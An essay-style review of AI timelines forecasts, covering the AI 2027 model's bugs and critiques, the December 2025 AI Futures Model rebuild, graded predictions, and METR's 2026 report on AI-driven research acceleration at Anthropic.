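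Lifland and his co-authors replied first in a comment and later in a long post, where they attributed the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, because he thought going from a 10% speedup to 20% was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. That part should have risen from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the total speedup 1.87 halfway through instead of 3.06. The corrected formula never gives a speedup below 1. Its values for past years roughly agreed with the average of six people's estimates, though Lifland and Kokotajlo were among the six. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

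### The December 2025 rebuild

The bug fix left another problem in the formula. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research and then got no better, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. In the growth law, this is true only if φ is zero. With Davidson's φ of 0.8, the benefit of a single doubling of research effort wears off once software is about 2.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been. By then, the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels out the extra effort. Lifland and his colleagues said they hadn't realised their model assumed this.

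They corrected it in the AI Futures Model of December 2025. With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in time horizons, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project gave a rough breakdown of the five years:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, and less speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
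| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and research staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input to research | About 1 year |

Fixing the interpolation bug accounted for half of the reduction in early speedup. The other half came from replacing Lifland's intended interpolation, which was also too optimistic. About three of the five years therefore came from changes in how the model represented research, which affected the forecast more than any new data about AI.

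The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress. The new one adds experiments. AI coders write these faster, but the company still has to run them on a limited number of chips, so each further improvement in coding helps less than the last. To keep accelerating, the company has to learn more from each experiment.

### Research taste and self-sustaining acceleration

The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" to mean skill at choosing a direction, selecting experiments and interpreting the results. The group tests whether improvements in taste alone could sustain an acceleration by checking whether each doubling of research uplift takes less time than the one before. The test starts after AI has fully automated AI research, and it holds coding ability and computing power fixed.

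The answer depends on three estimates: how much more value a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The group based the second estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Taste has to improve fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

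With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027's original takeoff model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at the AI 2027 ratio and 13 years at the new median ratio.

Takeoffs in the model are faster than the test suggests, because the company keeps adding chips and better coding still helps a little. The chance of acceleration is also higher in simulations where AI advances early. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the AI 2027 model. This is partly because the group assumed that coding and taste tend to improve quickly together.

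Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research instead implies that doublings get faster. He based it on past trends in algorithmic efficiency, and it produces acceleration only if research input keeps pace with software. The taste test assumes that experiments limit research, and checks whether gains in the skill of choosing them could produce acceleration. There is little direct evidence about that skill in AI, and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He didn't expect much new evidence on takeoff within a year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the exact value of any input.

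## Guessed inputs, probability ranges and the forecasts' record

AI 2027's timelines model built its probability curves from ranges supplied by the forecasters. For each uncertain input, a forecaster gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The code turned each range into a lognormal distribution, in which, for example, a value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

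Adding draws from such distributions gives later dates than the separate guesses might suggest. Suppose two pieces of work will each take three, six or twelve months, with equal probability. The median for each is six months, but the median total is fifteen, because the longest outcome is six months above the median and the shortest is only three months below it.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, adds up many guesses of this kind. It starts when AI systems max out METR's RE-Bench, defined as a score of 1.5, which is Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate for the best human. They guessed the time horizon, its doubling time and the speedup from AI on that date. The horizon then grows to about half a month of work on coding tasks with clear instructions and ready-made tests. The model adds a delay for each remaining difference between these tasks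 and real work. Using the central guesses, titotal counted about 18 months for the horizon to grow and 24.5 months for the other delays, before any speedup from AI.

Nobody can check most of these guesses yet, because they describe AI systems that don't exist. Some were also inconsistent with each other. The forecasters put the doubling time at about three months when AI maxes out RE-Bench, and used three months again for a stage about eight doublings later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should have fallen to little more than one month by then.

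RE-Bench was supposed to tie the method to data. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape and levels off at a ceiling, to past scores. They guessed a ceiling of 2.0, because data can't show where such a curve will level off until it has clearly started to flatten. When titotal let the software choose the ceiling, the fitted curve showed AI almost there already. Lifland rejected that fit because it levelled off at about 0.5, while METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. This is a good reason, but the forecast still depends on a guessed ceiling, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

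The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but the simulation instead used ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic entered by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The write-up explained that the curve probably predicted progress slightly too fast, since early 2025 had passed without a new top score. That would justify later dates, but Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than the curve's.

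titotal at first called this the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, believing that it left out the typed-in dates. They were in one of its tables, and titotal withdrew the accusation but still thought readers would assume that the fitted curve drove the simulation. Lifland agreed that the text was unclear and changed it. He defended the adjustment itself, partly because he thought the fit showed too little uncertainty. A forecaster who knows something the data leave out should use it, in his view. He did concede that the RE-Bench stage had little purpose and had survived because the team was short of time. The AI Futures Model dropped it.

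A simulation also shows only the uncertainty that someone puts into it. Every run of the time horizon method started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had wide error bars. If the true figure were half or twice that, the exponential forecast would move by one doubling, or 4.5 months. Using a single value, 10%, for the reduction in doubling time mattered much more, because the superexponential forecast depends heavily on it. Lifland gave the reduction a range in his May 2025 version, but kept the starting horizon fixed because he expected that varying it would have little effect.

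### The publicised graph

Many people encountered the forecast through a graph on the AI 2027 website. Kokotajlo and Alexander also shared the graph, which showed METR's measurements with a steep curve running through them into 2027. Alexander presented the curve as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo wrote that new data seemed consistent with it but that it was too early to tell.

The model did not produce the curve. Lifland told titotal that the curve was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The original version also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI systems, which fitted the curve less well.

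Lifland later found a coding error as well. The program had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. The resulting curve was at the edge of what the model's runs produced, and its horizons in 2025 were higher than those of a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and his co-authors apologised, but pointed out that the mistake had worked against them, because new AI systems would have looked further ahead of schedule on a graph of the real model.

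Lifland and Kokotajlo's later grading supports this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run for that scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Anyone who used the graph to judge the forecast in 2025 was therefore comparing progress with a curve that rose faster than the model's typical run.

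### Whether to publish and act on such models

titotal had no objection to toy models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint was about "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research", attaching them to a gripping story, and then watching people base life decisions on them. A physicist would want a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good record against existing data before anyone acted on it. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI.

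Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. They considered theirs the "least bad" timelines model available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and gave others something to correct. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, each received a $500 award. Their corrections, with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median under the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

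Some commenters denied that a bad model is better than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another commenter gave some weight to the authors' intuitions, but thought that a forecaster who picks a sensitive function and then picks inputs that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. A more sympathetic reader treated the model as a sanity check, showing only that the story didn't require a huge break from existing trends.

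Reading the original model as a sanity check seems about right, but that is a much weaker claim than a probability curve suggests to a casual visitor. Publishing the code let titotal find the errors within months, but few of the almost one million people who visited the site will have read the code.

The dispute over decisions is harder to settle. Lifland gave the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to betting that it will arrive late. He agreed with titotal about robust plans, but said that "extreme uncertainty" could mean giving an equal chance to each of the next thousand years or giving at least a little weight to the often short timelines of people at AI companies. These call for very different choices. One reader who accepted most of titotal's technical points added that robust plans may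 not exist in AI policy. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years should seek influence with the present government, while someone who expects it in thirty years should build expertise first. Such choices are hard to make without rough probabilities, but those don't have to come from this model.

### Forecasts and results

Correcting errors in the models has moved their forecasts in both directions. Newer growth figures made Davidson's date for human-level AI 13 years earlier, while corrections to AI 2027's time horizon method made its median more than two years later.

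Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 by comparing each quantity's actual growth rate with the predicted one. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the overall figure to 70–90%.

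These averages combine very different quantities. One critic noted that AI's uplift to software research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff, was only 17% of the predicted level in the first grading. Part of that shortfall arose because the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so the grading compared one of their guesses with another.

Their forecast dates have moved a good deal too. These are the medians after each forecaster adjusted for what the models leave out:

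| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The delay in December 2025 came largely from the rebuilt model, which predicted less help from AI before full coding automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the next shift mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling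 time, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the group had previously left unclear. Even under that assumption, the forecasters' ranges differed widely. Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland had moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, when his own median was 2030 and the model's was December 2028. In August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but three months later he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027.

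Forecasters who didn't use a takeoff model have also made large errors. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In January 2026, Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, extended METR's trend, raised the result a little by judgement, and predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), she called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But by November the longest horizon METR had reported was 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, so her January forecast was closer than she had thought in March.

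### METR's report on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

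Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). This was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. But the size of the miss depends on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speedup of only about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for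 May 2026 in one of their calculations.

All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending staff estimates of uplift gives mid-2028.

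They also filtered the AI Futures Model's runs, keeping only those that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the dates later. Filtering is a sensible way to update a model if its structure is right. But these runs come from a small and unusual part of the simulation. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the model lacks some cause of the speedup, filtering will select runs whose extreme inputs make up for the missing cause, and the dates those runs give for later milestones could be badly wrong.

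Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why the model missed. They tried changing its inputs and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. In one of their new extrapolations, uplift grows by a larger factor with each additional point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability. The August version had treated that growth as roughly exponential until shortly before the Automated Coder.

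AI may also have caused less of the speedup than METR guessed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which may be the same gain arriving later. If so, it would be a one-time increase and give no reason to expect further acceleration.

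*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power for experiments was a likely driver of the doubling. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little, but experiments also use computing power. If AI accounted for half of the doubling instead of 80%, it would have contributed a factor of 1.4.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. Many people with long timelines expect that step to be slow because other fields lack suitable training data, and METR's report doesn't address this. The objection doesn't affect the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher, but it weakens the group's forecast for white-collar work.

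Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks the report shows more than METR's guess about causes. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

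Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the original AI 2027 scenario and found that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 and 114 times too long. These findings don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, since research can speed up while horizons on everyday work lag far behind, but they make it risky to apply one company's speedup to the whole industry.

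In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new forecasts have moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
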